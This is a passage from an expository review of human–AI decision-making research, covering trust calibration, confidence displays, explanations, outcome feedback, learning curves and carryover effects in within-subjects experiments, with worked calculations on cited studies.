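Without context, the person gets 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 75 = 89% of clear scans right and 0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × 75 = 61% of blurred ones, an average of 75%. The persuasive display raises reliance by 20 points on both kinds of scan but leaves average accuracy unchanged, because the extra mistakes on blurred scans cancel the extra right answers on clear ones. The calibrating display lowers average reliance from 70% to 65% but raises average accuracy by five points. Accuracy would be highest, at 85%, if the person used the model's answer whenever the model was more likely than they were to be right, which means on every clear scan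 and no blurred one.

People can also trust a model too little. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), workers followed a strong AI on 70% of the questions where they disagreed with it. A simulated rule that used the worker's confidence and the AI's accuracy on each question followed the AI on about 92% and was more accurate than the workers. But people don't usually know how accurate the AI is on a new question, so the rule had an advantage.

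### Confidence scores on individual cases

In the income task, Zhang and colleagues showed confidence scores to half of their 72 main participants. These people switched to the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while the others switched at about the same rate whatever the confidence (F(4,256) = 15.8, p < 0.001 for the difference in pattern). The scores had a similar effect on people who had to delegate without seeing the model's answer.

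However, final accuracy did not improve. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the model was right 75% of the time. The model was more accurate at every level of confidence, so participants would, on average, have done best to accept all its answers. Being more selective at low confidence was therefore unlikely to help. At high confidence, participants seldom disagreed with the model, so switching to its answer more often changed few answers.

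Another nine people saw explanations instead of confidence scores, and their switching did not follow the model's confidence. The charts did contain that information, because the model's confidence is low when the bars for and against a high income nearly cancel out. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people only checked whether the biggest factors looked sensible. But each group compared had only nine people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

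Later studies give a mixed picture of confidence information:

- In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), 196 people saw percentages for two models and rated the one with the better figures as more trustworthy, by about 0.7 standard deviations. This shows that people can tell two models apart, but not that they know when to trust either one.
- *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three ways of improving people's use of advice from a language model. Highlighting uncertainty had the least effect on reliance.
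- In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer in a question-answering task. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.
- *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports better decisions after adjusting a calibrated model using prospect theory, an account of how people respond to risk.

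Zhang and colleagues' finding may not apply to other tasks, because their participants got outcome feedback throughout and so had a chance to learn that the scores were accurate.

### Model accuracy and faithful explanations

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied a model's accuracy and the *fidelity* of its explanations, meaning how truthfully they represent the model. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled the same tweets again with a classifier's help. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, depending on the condition. Some participants saw the four words that most influenced the classifier's decision, some saw four random words, and others saw no explanation. The analysis covers 286 people, or about 32 in each of the nine conditions.

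In each cell below, the number is average rated trust. The percentage shows how often people changed a right label to the classifier's wrong one when they had the chance.

| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0; 6% | 2.7; 36% | 2.7; 17% |
| 76% | 2.6; 11% | 2.6; 12% | 2.2; 13% |
| 3% | 2.0; 9% | 1.9; 7% | 2.0; 7% |

The classifier's accuracy affected rated trust more than explanations did, and no explanation raised trust. Random words lowered trust in the 76% accurate classifier by 0.4 points. Both kinds of explanation lowered trust in the best classifier by 0.3 points, but that result is borderline given the number of comparisons.

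Papenmeier and colleagues see a mismatch between what people reported and what they did. People who saw the best classifier without explanations trusted it most but were rarely misled by it. But the percentages measure overreliance, not trust in general. Someone who trusts a classifier that is right 97% of the time and still catches its one mistake is well calibrated. The best classifier also made at most about one mistake per person, so the gap between 36% and 6% reflects roughly eleven people compared with two.

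### Explanations compared with outcome feedback

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations with information about results. In two experiments with 1,511 people in total, participants estimated how likely couples were to want a second date after speed dating. They first judged 12 couples without help, including two for practice, then revised each estimate after seeing the prediction of a model that was about 79% accurate.

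Some participants also saw a *global* explanation of what influenced the model's predictions in general, or a *local* one of what influenced its prediction for that couple. Half the groups learned the actual outcome after each revised estimate.

Ahn and colleagues measured trust by behaviour, using the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

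If someone starts at 40% and the model's estimate is 80%, a final estimate of 60% gives a weight of 0.5. A final estimate of 90% overshoots the model's estimate and gives 1.25, while 30% moves away from it and gives −0.25. The researchers left out cases where the first estimate was within 15 points of the model's, because small changes there produce erratic weights.

The table gives effects in standard deviations, with 95% intervals. The estimates are the midpoints of the published intervals, and a negative effect on error is an improvement.

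| Addition | Weight of advice, experiment 1 | Weight of advice, experiment 2 | Error, experiment 1 | Error, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | 0.30 (0.16 to 0.44) | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.44) | −0.16 (−0.27 to −0.06) | −0.05 (−0.17 to 0.06) |
| Global explanation | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.29) | 0.09 (−0.08 to 0.26) | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.04) | 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.12) |
| Local explanation | 0.13 (0.00 to 0.27) | 0.14 (−0.03 to 0.30) | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) |

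Feedback clearly increased reliance, and explanations probably did too, but less than half as much. Averaging the two experiments, with more weight on the more precise one, gives effects on reliance of about 0.12 for global explanations, 0.14 for local ones and 0.29 for feedback. All three intervals exclude zero, so Ahn and colleagues may be too pessimistic in concluding that explanations had no robust effect.

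The gain in accuracy from feedback is doubtful because it depends on how the researchers scored the estimates. They used *absolute error*, the distance between the estimate and the outcome, where the outcome is 100% if the couple had a second date and 0% if not. This measure rewards exaggerated estimates. If a couple has a 70% chance of a second date, an estimate of 70% has an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but an estimate of 100% has an expected error of 0.30.

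Feedback made people's final estimates more extreme. The share that overshot the advice rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. *Squared error*, which set participants' bonuses, doesn't reward this kind of exaggeration. Feedback had almost no effect on squared error across the two experiments (−0.005, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.08), so people relied more on the model without clearly making better predictions.

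People who received feedback also relied less on the model immediately after its advice made an estimate worse. That may be an overreaction, since even a good model sometimes gives bad advice.

### Answering first, and the effect of explanations

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner et al.) tested whether the effect of explanations depends on when people see the model's answer. In the student task, 298 participants imagined working in a university's student support office. Each used a one-step or two-step workflow, with or without explanations. The explanations listed the three facts that best supported the model's prediction and highlighted them in the student's record.

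People's final answers were right 73% of the time, no better than the model's. They agreed with the model in 73% of cases, which implies they accepted about 82% of its right answers and half of its wrong ones.

Answering first raised overreliance, both with and without explanations. But all participants saw the same four wrong predictions, so the result might not hold for other wrong predictions. Agreement across all 15 cases rose only slightly (p = 0.06).

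The workflow had no overall effect on rated trust, but it may have changed the effect of explanations:

| Rated trust (1 to 5) | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 3.25 | 3.09 |
| Two-step | 3.20 | 3.34 |

Trust was 0.16 points lower with explanations in the one-step workflow and 0.14 points higher with them in the two-step workflow. Neither change is reliable on its own, based on the published averages and standard deviations. The 0.30-point difference between them is about twice its standard error, and the researchers found stronger evidence for it in their full analysis (p < 0.01). This suggests that Papenmeier and colleagues' finding that explanations never raised trust may not apply to every workflow.

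The effect of the workflow on rated trust also depended on participants' self-rated *domain knowledge*. People with little knowledge trusted the model more in the one-step workflow, while those with at least adequate knowledge trusted it more when they answered first. The researchers suggest that more knowledgeable people saw the model confirm their own reasoning.

People who rated their knowledge higher also trusted the model more overall, but they did not rely on it more. They rated their knowledge after the task, so agreeing with the model may have made some of them feel more knowledgeable.

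### How closely are rated trust and reliance related?

In the same experiment, rated trust correlated at only 0.25 with both agreement and the switch rate. Spillner and colleagues conclude that questionnaires and behaviour measure different things, since two measures of the same thing would usually correlate above 0.5 or 0.7.

That is probably right, but 0.25 understates the link because 15 cases give a noisy measure of each person's reliance. Suppose everyone had the same tendency to accept 82% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Luck alone would still make their agreement rates vary:

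- standard deviation from luck = √(11 × 0.82 × 0.18 + 4 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 15 = 0.108
- observed standard deviation = 0.125
- share of the variance not due to luck = (0.125² − 0.108²) / 0.125² = 0.25

Even a perfect measure of people's underlying reliance would then correlate with their agreement rate at only about √0.25 = 0.5. This ceiling would be somewhat higher if some cases were much easier to agree on than others. More trials per person would give a better estimate.

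Other evidence suggests the link between trust and behaviour is weak. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies of automation and found that the correlation between trust and dependence across people was quite low on average. Rated trust can also stay the same while decisions improve, as it did in the landing task.

People have reasons other than trust to rely on a model. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students doubted AI's competence but used it heavily, partly because it was available at two in the morning. Self-confidence also affects reliance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence in one's first answer cut the odds of adopting conflicting advice by about 42%.

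### Questionnaires or behaviour?

The main argument for behavioural measures is that a decision's outcome depends on what people do, which is why Zhang and colleagues measured only behaviour. But behaviour doesn't show why someone followed the advice, or whether they would choose to use the system again. Spillner and colleagues recommend using both behavioural measures and questionnaires, with more attention to questionnaires when the aim is a system people will accept.

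Scores on good trust questionnaires change with a system's quality. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes work by McGrath and colleagues (2025), who tested a 12-item trust scale and a three-item version. Scores on both changed when the researchers changed how trustworthy the system was, and scores on the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on it. However, people may not act on that intention, and a high score doesn't show good judgement.

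Researchers also disagree about which behaviour to measure. Ahn and colleagues prefer the weight of advice because overreliance and underreliance depend on the model's mistakes as well as the person's choices. Raees and Papangelis argue that measures that ignore whether the advice was right can't show whether relying on it was appropriate. Reporting the weight of advice or the switch rate separately for right and wrong advice would address both concerns.

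That solution requires a known right answer. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an assistant argued that a proposed budget was too high, and the researchers counted a change from approval to rejection as following the assistant. This measures the assistant's influence without establishing whether the budget was too high, so it can't show whether people were right to follow the assistant.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, think calibration is the wrong goal for many such decisions. In their example, a hiker caught in a storm asks an AI for the shortest path. The AI answers correctly, but the path has no shelter, and the hiker slips and is injured. The hiker's trust in the answer was justified, but distance was the wrong thing to ask about. This objection matters more for real decisions where people must first work out what they want than for tasks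 with a clear question and a known answer, like those in most of these experiments.

### Wording and timing of trust questions

Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the most commonly used trust questionnaire on 1,485 people who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. The answers fitted two separate scores, one for trust and one for distrust, better than the single score the questionnaire was designed to give.

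This affects scales that reverse negative items and then average all the items. Ruth, the invented participant who followed every piece of advice, got a neutral 3.0 that way. Scoring her trust and distrust items separately gives 3.5 for trust and 4 for distrust, which shows she was both fairly trusting and wary. Part of such a split could arise because some people tend to agree with any statement.

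People may also understand a question differently from the researcher. Papenmeier and colleagues' participants rated the 97% accurate classifier as more predictable than the 3% accurate one (3.2 against 2.1 without explanations). The two were equally predictable, because the 3% classifier always gave the opposite answer to the 97% one. People may have taken "predictable" to mean that the classifier gave the answer they expected.

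Asking people how much they trust the system as a whole can also miss calibrated trust. In *Why not both?*, people who saw the model's probabilities trusted its confident predictions more, but only asking about each prediction could show this.

Spillner and colleagues asked about trust before revealing anyone's score, so the ratings could not reflect how well people had done. They may partly reflect agreement with the model instead. In an experiment by Lu and Yin (2021), cited by Ahn and colleagues, people with little feedback judged a model by how often it agreed with them.

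People may also rate their trust lower if asked just after the model makes an obvious mistake than if asked after several good answers. Asking repeatedly would show how trust changes over a session, but it could make people pay more attention to the model's reliability.

### When agreement is not trust

People can agree with a model by coincidence, so two people with the same agreement rate can differ greatly in how often the model changes their answers. Suppose Ida's first answers match the model's on 12 of 15 cases, and she never changes her mind. Jon's first answers match on only 6, but he switches to the model's answer on 6 of the other 9. Both end up agreeing with the model on 80% of cases.

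The student experiment allows a rough estimate of how much agreement comes from such matches. If people almost always keep a first answer that the model supports, then:

agreement = match rate + (1 − match rate) × switch rate

With agreement of 73% and a switch rate of 35%, the match rate is about 59%, so roughly four-fifths of the agreement would have occurred without the model. In a one-step workflow, researchers can estimate the match rate by asking a separate group to judge the same cases without the model.

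Counting only initial disagreements, which Raees and Papangelis call the *appropriateness view*, avoids this problem but misses the effect of reassurance. Someone unsure of a wrong answer might have reconsidered it if the model had not agreed. To measure that effect, researchers could let a control group revise its answers without advice and compare how often each group corrects its mistakes.

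## What changes in people over repeated trials?

People change during an experiment even when the display stays the same. In one large study, they took 31.7 seconds to make their first decision and 13.2 seconds to make their fifteenth. Their accuracy, reliance on the model and ratings of it can also rise or fall. Seeing a model's mistakes early sometimes makes people more cautious about it later, although this effect was small when people could easily check its answers. Telling people the correct answers may help them learn when to follow a model, but few experiments have tested this directly.

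### Five changes that look alike

At least five changes can take place at once, and an average over all trials can't separate them.

| Change | Effect on the average | Pattern that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at the task | Faster and more accurate decisions | People's own first answers improve, and stay better with a new display or no model |
| Fluency with the display | Faster decisions | Times jump back up when the layout changes, but first answers are as good as before |
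| Knowledge of where the model errs | More accurate final answers | People reject more of the model's wrong answers but no more of its right ones |
| Shifting standards for ratings | Higher or lower ratings | People rate the same example differently at the start and at the end |
| Fatigue | Slower decisions, or faster and more careless ones | Performance recovers after a break |

Skill and knowledge of the model are especially easy to confuse, because both raise final accuracy. Suppose people use a two-step workflow with a model that is right 70% of the time, in a task with two possible answers. In this invented example, final accuracy rises by six points between the first and second halves of the session, for one of two reasons:

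| | First half | Second half, if skill grew | Second half, if knowledge of the model grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 65% | 75% | 65% |
| Switches to the model when it disagrees and is right | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Switches to the model when it disagrees and is wrong | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Final accuracy | 67% | 73% | 73% |

Accuracy in the first half is 0.7 × (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.4) + 0.3 × (0.65 × 0.6) = 0.67. The two second halves have the same final accuracy, but only the people in the middle column would also have improved at the task without the model. Those in the last column would lose their gain if the model began to make different mistakes.

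Fatigue can hide the other changes. If practice raises accuracy by four points over a session and fatigue lowers it by four, average accuracy stays flat. In the experiment by Glasgow and colleagues, people who never saw similar cases predicted the classifier's decisions better in the second block than in the first, then did worse again in the third. They may have learned and then tired, but the classifier's decisions about the photographs in the last block may also have been harder to predict.

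### How quickly people speed up

A common description of practice is the *power curve*:

T(n) = T(1) × n^(−b)

Here T(n) is the time a person takes on trial n, and b sets how steeply that time falls. Every doubling of the number of trials cuts the time by the same proportion, so the time drops quickly over the first trials and slowly after that.

Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, provides good data for trying this out. In the study, 1,854 American adults each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to violate a hate speech policy. No model advised them. They took an average of 31.7 seconds on the first pair, 21.1 on the second and 13.2 on the fifteenth. The first and last times give:

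- b = ln(31.7 / 13.2) / ln(15) = 0.876 / 2.708 = 0.324
- predicted time for the second pair = 31.7 × 2^(−0.324) = 25.3 seconds

People were about four seconds faster on the second pair than the curve predicts, so the early drop is steeper than the curve's. The curve's exponent, b, is 0.59 between the first and second pairs but only 0.23 between the second and the fifteenth. Davidson fitted a curve of this form to all the pairs, allowing for some people always being faster than others, and got 0.273. On that estimate, each doubling of the number of pairs cuts the time by 17%.

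People probably sped up most at the start because they needed to read the policy carefully only once. It was 77 words long, which takes about 20 seconds to read in full. The 10.6 seconds they saved on the second pair might therefore reflect no improvement in judgement.

The later speed-up is harder to interpret. The pairs came in random order, so easier pairs can't explain it. But the task had no correct answers, so the times don't show whether people became more skilled or just less careful. Researchers could check by looking at pairs in which one post was far more offensive than the other. If people chose the milder post more often towards the end, they were probably losing concentration.

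Practice had a much larger effect than difficulty on how long people took. They took 31% longer when both posts contained the same slur, which made the choice harder, but 140% longer on the first pair than on the last. Even a small imbalance in which trials come first could therefore outweigh the effect of a display.

### Power curve or exponential curve?

Psychologists disagree about the shape of the practice curve. In *Refining the Law of Practice*, Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018) compare the power curve with an exponential one. Both versions include a floor, the fastest time a person could reach with unlimited practice. Each trial closes some proportion of the gap between the person's current time and that floor. This proportion stays the same in an exponential curve but shrinks with practice in a power curve.

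Early researchers usually averaged the times of many people and found that the power curve fitted better. Newell and Rosenbloom got this result in all 15 data sets they examined in 1981. In 2000, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted a curve to each person separately. The exponential fitted better in more than 80% of individual cases, according to *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, a study of the sense of balance that found a similar pattern in its own data.

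Averaging can create a power-like curve because people learn at different speeds. Suppose two people both start 20 seconds slower than their best possible time. With each trial, the fast learner cuts the remaining gap by half and the slow learner cuts it by a tenth.

| Trial | Fast learner: seconds above floor | Slow learner: seconds above floor | Average | Drop in the average since the previous trial |
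|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | – |
| 2 | 10.0 | 18.0 | 14.0 | 30% |
| 3 | 5.0 | 16.2 | 10.6 | 24% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 14.6 | 8.5 | 19% |
| 11 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 10% |

Both people follow an exponential curve exactly, but their average improves by a smaller and smaller proportion, as a power curve does. This happens because the fast learner contributes most of the early improvement and then has little left to gain.

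The three average times from the content-moderation study are not enough to determine which curve its participants followed. A power curve with a floor of 12.3 seconds and an exponential curve with a floor of 13.2 seconds both pass through all three. Even on the fifth pair, the two curves differ by only 1.6 seconds.

Evans and colleagues also found that, in most of the tasks they reanalysed, a *delayed exponential* described improvement better than either standard curve. On this curve, performance improves slowly at first, then faster, then levels off. One possible reason for the delay is that people start with a laborious method and then discover a better one.

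People could also learn suddenly where a model errs. In the Mars-landing task, the computer failed only in particular weather, and a participant who spotted this could start rejecting its bad advice on the next trial. If some people spotted it on the third trial and others on the eighth, average accuracy would rise smoothly even though each person's accuracy had jumped. Researchers would need to look at individual results to see the jumps.

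### Early mistakes and first impressions

What people learn about a model may depend on when it makes mistakes. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, asked 110 students to check whether kitchen staff were following rules such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The students searched 30 cooking videos with the help of a model that recognised actions and objects. Four of the rules involved things the model recognised well, and four involved things it recognised badly. About half the students started with the rules that exposed its weaknesses, and the rest started with the other four. Within each group, about half also saw explanations of the model's answers.

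Students who saw the model's weaknesses first judged more of the rules correctly. The reported statistics imply a difference of about half a standard deviation, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. But they also underestimated how well the model recognised the things it was good at, even though they had seen those successes most recently. Their first impression seems to have outweighed their later experience.

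Nourani and colleagues reasonably conclude that seeing strengths first leads to overreliance, but they inferred this from the number of mistakes and from how much students said they had used the explanations. They did not directly count how often students accepted wrong search results.

Explanations did not remove the effect of order. They made students more confident when predicting the model's answers to new searches, but no more accurate. Students predicted about 60% of the answers correctly with or without explanations, when guessing would give 50%.

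In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) found much weaker effects in two larger experiments. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where an image classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The classifier was fictitious, so the researchers could control when it made mistakes.

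In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 photographs each. The classifier's box was right 60% of the time for everyone, but its mistakes came mostly early, mostly late or evenly throughout, depending on the participant. Agreement was the share of the classifier's box that the participant's final box covered.

| Boxes right, first half then second half | Agreement with wrong boxes, easy photographs | Agreement with wrong boxes, hard photographs | Rated accuracy and trust (1 to 7) |
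|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, then 80% | 14% | 19% | 3.06 |
| 60% throughout | 15% | 24% | 3.11 |
| 80%, then 40% | 13% | 24% | 3.13 |

Someone who placed every box perfectly would score 12.5% in the two agreement columns, because half the wrong boxes overlapped the face by a quarter and the rest missed it completely. People were close to this perfect score on easy photographs, whatever the order. Those who saw many mistakes early agreed with wrong boxes about five percentage points less on hard photographs, but their ratings of the classifier hardly differed from anyone else's.

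The second experiment tested whether an impression lasts from one session to the next. The classifier's accuracy in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the group. The 354 participants then saw a message for five seconds that the model was updating based on feedback from all users. In the second session, everyone saw the same 40 photographs in the same order, and 60% of the boxes were right.

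| First-session accuracy | Agreement in the first session | Agreement in the second session | Rating after the second session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42% | 63% | 3.38 |
| 60% | 57% | 62% | 3.43 |
| 80% | 70% | 61% | 3.34 |

The groups behaved very differently in the first session but almost identically in the second. The top and bottom rows differ by only two points in the second session, with a 95% interval of about −0.5 to 4.5 based on the published standard deviations, so the experiment rules out a large lasting effect on agreement. A lasting first impression would also have made people who had seen the worst model agree less, but they agreed slightly more.

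### Why the order experiments disagree

The two teams reached different conclusions partly because people could check the model more easily in the face task than in the kitchen task. The face photographs contained everything people needed to judge each box on its merits. In the kitchen task, checking a search result meant watching videos, and finding something the model had missed could mean watching many. People who can't check every answer have to rely on a general impression of the model. This would also explain why, in the face task, early mistakes mattered only for hard photographs.

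Pesenti and colleagues stress two other differences. The students in the kitchen task couldn't correct the model's mistakes, and they chose which results to inspect, so the researchers had less control over what the students saw.

The message about an update may explain the result of the second face experiment, because people who believed the model had changed had good reason to set aside their old impression. Every group saw the message, so the experiment can't show whether an impression would last without the message.

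Chance may also explain part of the difference. The kitchen study was about a third the size of each face experiment, and its interval is wide enough to include a small effect. The results do agree that when order affected people's behaviour within a session, early mistakes made them more careful.

If the difference is mainly due to how easy answers are to check, context that helps people check an answer should reduce the effect of first impressions. The explanations in the kitchen task did not reduce this effect, but they may not have made checking easy enough.

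### Changing ratings of an unchanging system

People's ratings of a model can change over time even when its accuracy stays the same. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026), Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan kept a system at 80% accuracy through three rounds of cases and asked people to estimate its accuracy after each round.

| Task | People | Cases per round | Estimated accuracy, first to last round |
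|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faces in images | 107 | 30 | Fell |
| Classifying textbook passages, fixed order | 144 | 15 | Rose |
| Classifying textbook passages, counterbalanced order | 94 | 15 | Rose |

All three changes were statistically reliable. In the counterbalanced experiment, people rated the system as improving even though easier or more impressive passages could not have been concentrated in the last round. The rise was smaller there, with the round explaining 4.5% of the variation in estimates, compared with about 17% in the fixed-order experiment. The fixed order may have caused part of the larger rise, but the participants also differed. They were online workers in the fixed-order experiment and computer science students in the counterbalanced one.

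The pattern over the rounds does not seem to come from people expecting the system to improve. The researchers told some participants that it would learn from their corrections, although it never did, and told others only that human researchers would review their responses. The pattern did not differ reliably between the groups.

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the direction of the drift depends on how subjective the task is. A box that misses a face is plainly wrong, and people may remember such mistakes. With the textbook passages, the system also listed the five words that had most influenced its answer. People can disagree about which words matter most, and participants may have gradually come to accept the system's reasoning. This explanation is plausible, but the image and text tasks also differed in other ways, including whether the system gave reasons, so the experiments did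 not isolate the effect of subjectivity.

Ratings can change even when people's standards haven't. If a system is right 80% of the time, someone whose estimate of its accuracy rises from 65% to 80% has become a better judge of it, while someone who goes from 80% to 95% has become a worse one. Researchers can tell whether people's judgment has improved or worsened if they ask for a percentage and know the true figure. A trust rating from 1 to 7 has no true value, so they would need another check, such as asking people to rate the same recorded example at the beginning and the end.

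### What outcome feedback teaches

People can learn a model's accuracy much more easily if they find out the correct answers. Without outcome feedback, they can only compare the model's answers with their own. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time on a task with two possible answers, and the person and the model make mistakes independently. Then:

agreement = 0.7 × model accuracy + 0.3 × (1 − model accuracy)

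A model that is right 80% of the time agrees with this person on 62% of cases, and a model that is right 60% of the time agrees on 54%. The models differ by 20 points in accuracy but by only eight points in agreement.

Even with feedback, people need many trials to learn where a model errs. Someone who sees 30 cases, divided equally among four kinds, sees only seven or eight of each. If the model is right on 70% of one kind, the accuracy they observe will typically be off by about 17 percentage points. Showing people the model's record on each kind of case could give them a more accurate figure from the start.

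*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies in a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. That review had found that people working with a model did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Participants in these studies completed a median of 30 main trials, usually in a single session. Only 10 of the studies gave outcome feedback, and only three of those tracked how people's use of the model changed over the trials.

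Berger and colleagues then compared results with and without feedback. Their measure, *Hedges' g*, is the difference in performance between the person-and-model team and the better of the two alone, in standard deviations. A negative value means the team did worse.

| Conditions | Number of results | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
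| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Teams that had explanations but no feedback clearly did worse than the better partner alone. Teams that had both tended to do better than that partner, but the interval for this effect includes zero. The estimated difference between the two groups of teams is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. In studies without explanations, there was no evidence that feedback made a difference. The researchers suggest that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the model was right, and so learn which explanations to believe.

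They also warn that the comparison is correlational. None of the 74 studies varied feedback within an experiment, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways, such as using tasks that were easier to learn. The direction of the results stayed the same when the researchers controlled for other features of the studies one at a time. But the 24 results with both explanations and feedback come from only four studies, including the one by Alufaisan and colleagues, and that is too few to rule out such differences.

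Ahn and colleagues' speed-dating experiments, which were not in the review, assigned feedback at random. Feedback increased reliance without clearly improving predictions. This is stronger causal evidence than the reanalysis, and less encouraging, but it comes from a single task in which people made only ten main predictions with the model's help.

Feedback may also need other information on the screen to be useful. In three data sets that recorded every trial, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a more accurate model only when they had informative signals. Someone who learns that the model was wrong on the last case can apply that to the next one only if they can see what the two cases have in common.

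## How does learning across trials distort a comparison?

Learning during an experiment can make helpful context look useless or harmful, or exaggerate its benefit, when the same people work both with and without it. They carry what they learned in the first half of the session into the second. Counterbalancing the order removes the effect of ordinary practice from the comparison, but not the effect of knowledge that people gain from the context and keep after it disappears.

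### The same effect in two orders

Suppose people judge half their cases with context and half without, and all of the following are true:

- Beginners without context get 60% of cases right.
- Context adds 10 points while it is on screen.
- Practice adds 8 points by the second half.
- People who had context first remember some of what it taught them, which adds 6 points in the later half without it.

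| Order | First half | Second half | Apparent effect of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context first | 60 + 10 = 70% | 60 + 8 + 6 = 74% | 70 − 74 = −4 |
| Context second | 60% | 60 + 8 + 10 = 78% | 78 − 60 = +18 |

The true effect is 10 points in both rows. Researchers who gave everyone context first would conclude that it lowers accuracy by 4 points, and researchers who gave it to everyone second would conclude that it raises accuracy by 18. Recruiting more people would make these estimates more precise but would not remove the bias.

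*Within-Subjects Designs* (Greenwald, 1976) gives an example of a fixed-order confound. A researcher tests people's motor skill under quiet noise on the first day, louder noise on the second and the loudest on the third. If people get better with practice, their improvement can hide any harm from the noise.

Suppose instead that half the participants take each order, and the researchers average the two results. They get (−4 + 18) / 2 = 7 points, which is much closer to the truth but still 3 points too low.

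### What counterbalancing leaves behind

A short calculation accounts for the missing 3 points. Let e be the effect of context and p the effect of practice. Let c be the carryover from a first half with context into a second half without it, and n the carryover from a first half without context into a second half with it.

- Context first: (60 + e) − (60 + p + c) = e − p − c
- Context second: (60 + e + p + n) − 60 = e + p + n
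- Average of the two: e − (c − n) / 2

Practice cancels out because one order subtracts it and the other adds it. The carryovers cancel only if they are equal. Otherwise, half the difference between them remains, which here is (6 − 0) / 2 = 3 points. *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials* (Koner, 2024) derives the same result for medical crossover trials, in which patients take two treatments in counterbalanced order.

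Unequal carryover can even reverse a result. In an invented example from the teaching page *Carryover Effects*, people score 8 in condition A and 5 in condition B when each comes first. When each comes second, they score 10 in A and 15 in B. A is 3 points better when each comes first, but the counterbalanced averages are 9 for A and 10 for B, so B appears better.

Psychologists call this *asymmetric transfer*. According to Greenwald, Poulton warned in 1973 and 1974 that experience with one condition often changes the effect of another. Poulton concluded that researchers should ordinarily avoid within-subjects designs, or back them up with results from separate groups.

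Greenwald accepted that the problem was real but didn't think separate groups were automatically the right standard. People who see only one condition adapt to it, which also affects their performance. An analyst who always uses the same screen resembles a participant in a separate group, while one who switches between screens all day may be more like a participant who sees both conditions.

### Why context carries over unequally

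Context makes unequal carryover likely because people can't unlearn what they learn from it. In the income task, people who start without the charts don't have this knowledge to carry into the second half. They improve only through practice, which people in both orders get.

Medicine has a close parallel. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* points out that when researchers compare a drug with a placebo, carryover mainly affects patients who take the drug first. If the drug is still working in the second period, the placebo seems effective.

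How much carryover distorts a comparison probably depends on the kind of context. A chart of incomes by occupation, or of the model's accuracy by level of education, contains general facts that apply to every later case, whereas one patient's clinical history is of little use in judging the next patient. Carryover should therefore distort within-subjects tests of context about the data or the model more than tests of context about individual cases. Spitzer and colleagues avoided this distortion in their test of such charts because each group saw only one version of the display.

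Drug researchers can often reduce carryover with a washout period, during which the drug leaves the body. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (Shi and Ye, 2023) discusses carryover that a washout may not remove because the first treatment has changed how people behave. Its example is a trial of two ways to prevent HIV, a vaginal ring replaced monthly and a daily pill. Someone who has got used to the ring might find it harder to start taking the pill.

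People may also retain what they learn from contextual information. A two-week gap seems to have been enough for the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study to forget predictions about individual patients, but they would be less likely to forget a simple rule about when the model fails.

Carryover can also be harmful. People who rely on a chart may not learn to judge cases themselves, and may do worse once it is removed. If the carryover in the example were −6 points instead of +6, the group that had context first would score 70% and then 62%, an apparent gain of 8 points. Averaging that with the other group's 18 gives 13, which is 3 points too high. Shi and Ye show that carryover in this direction also makes researchers more likely to report a benefit that doesn't exist.

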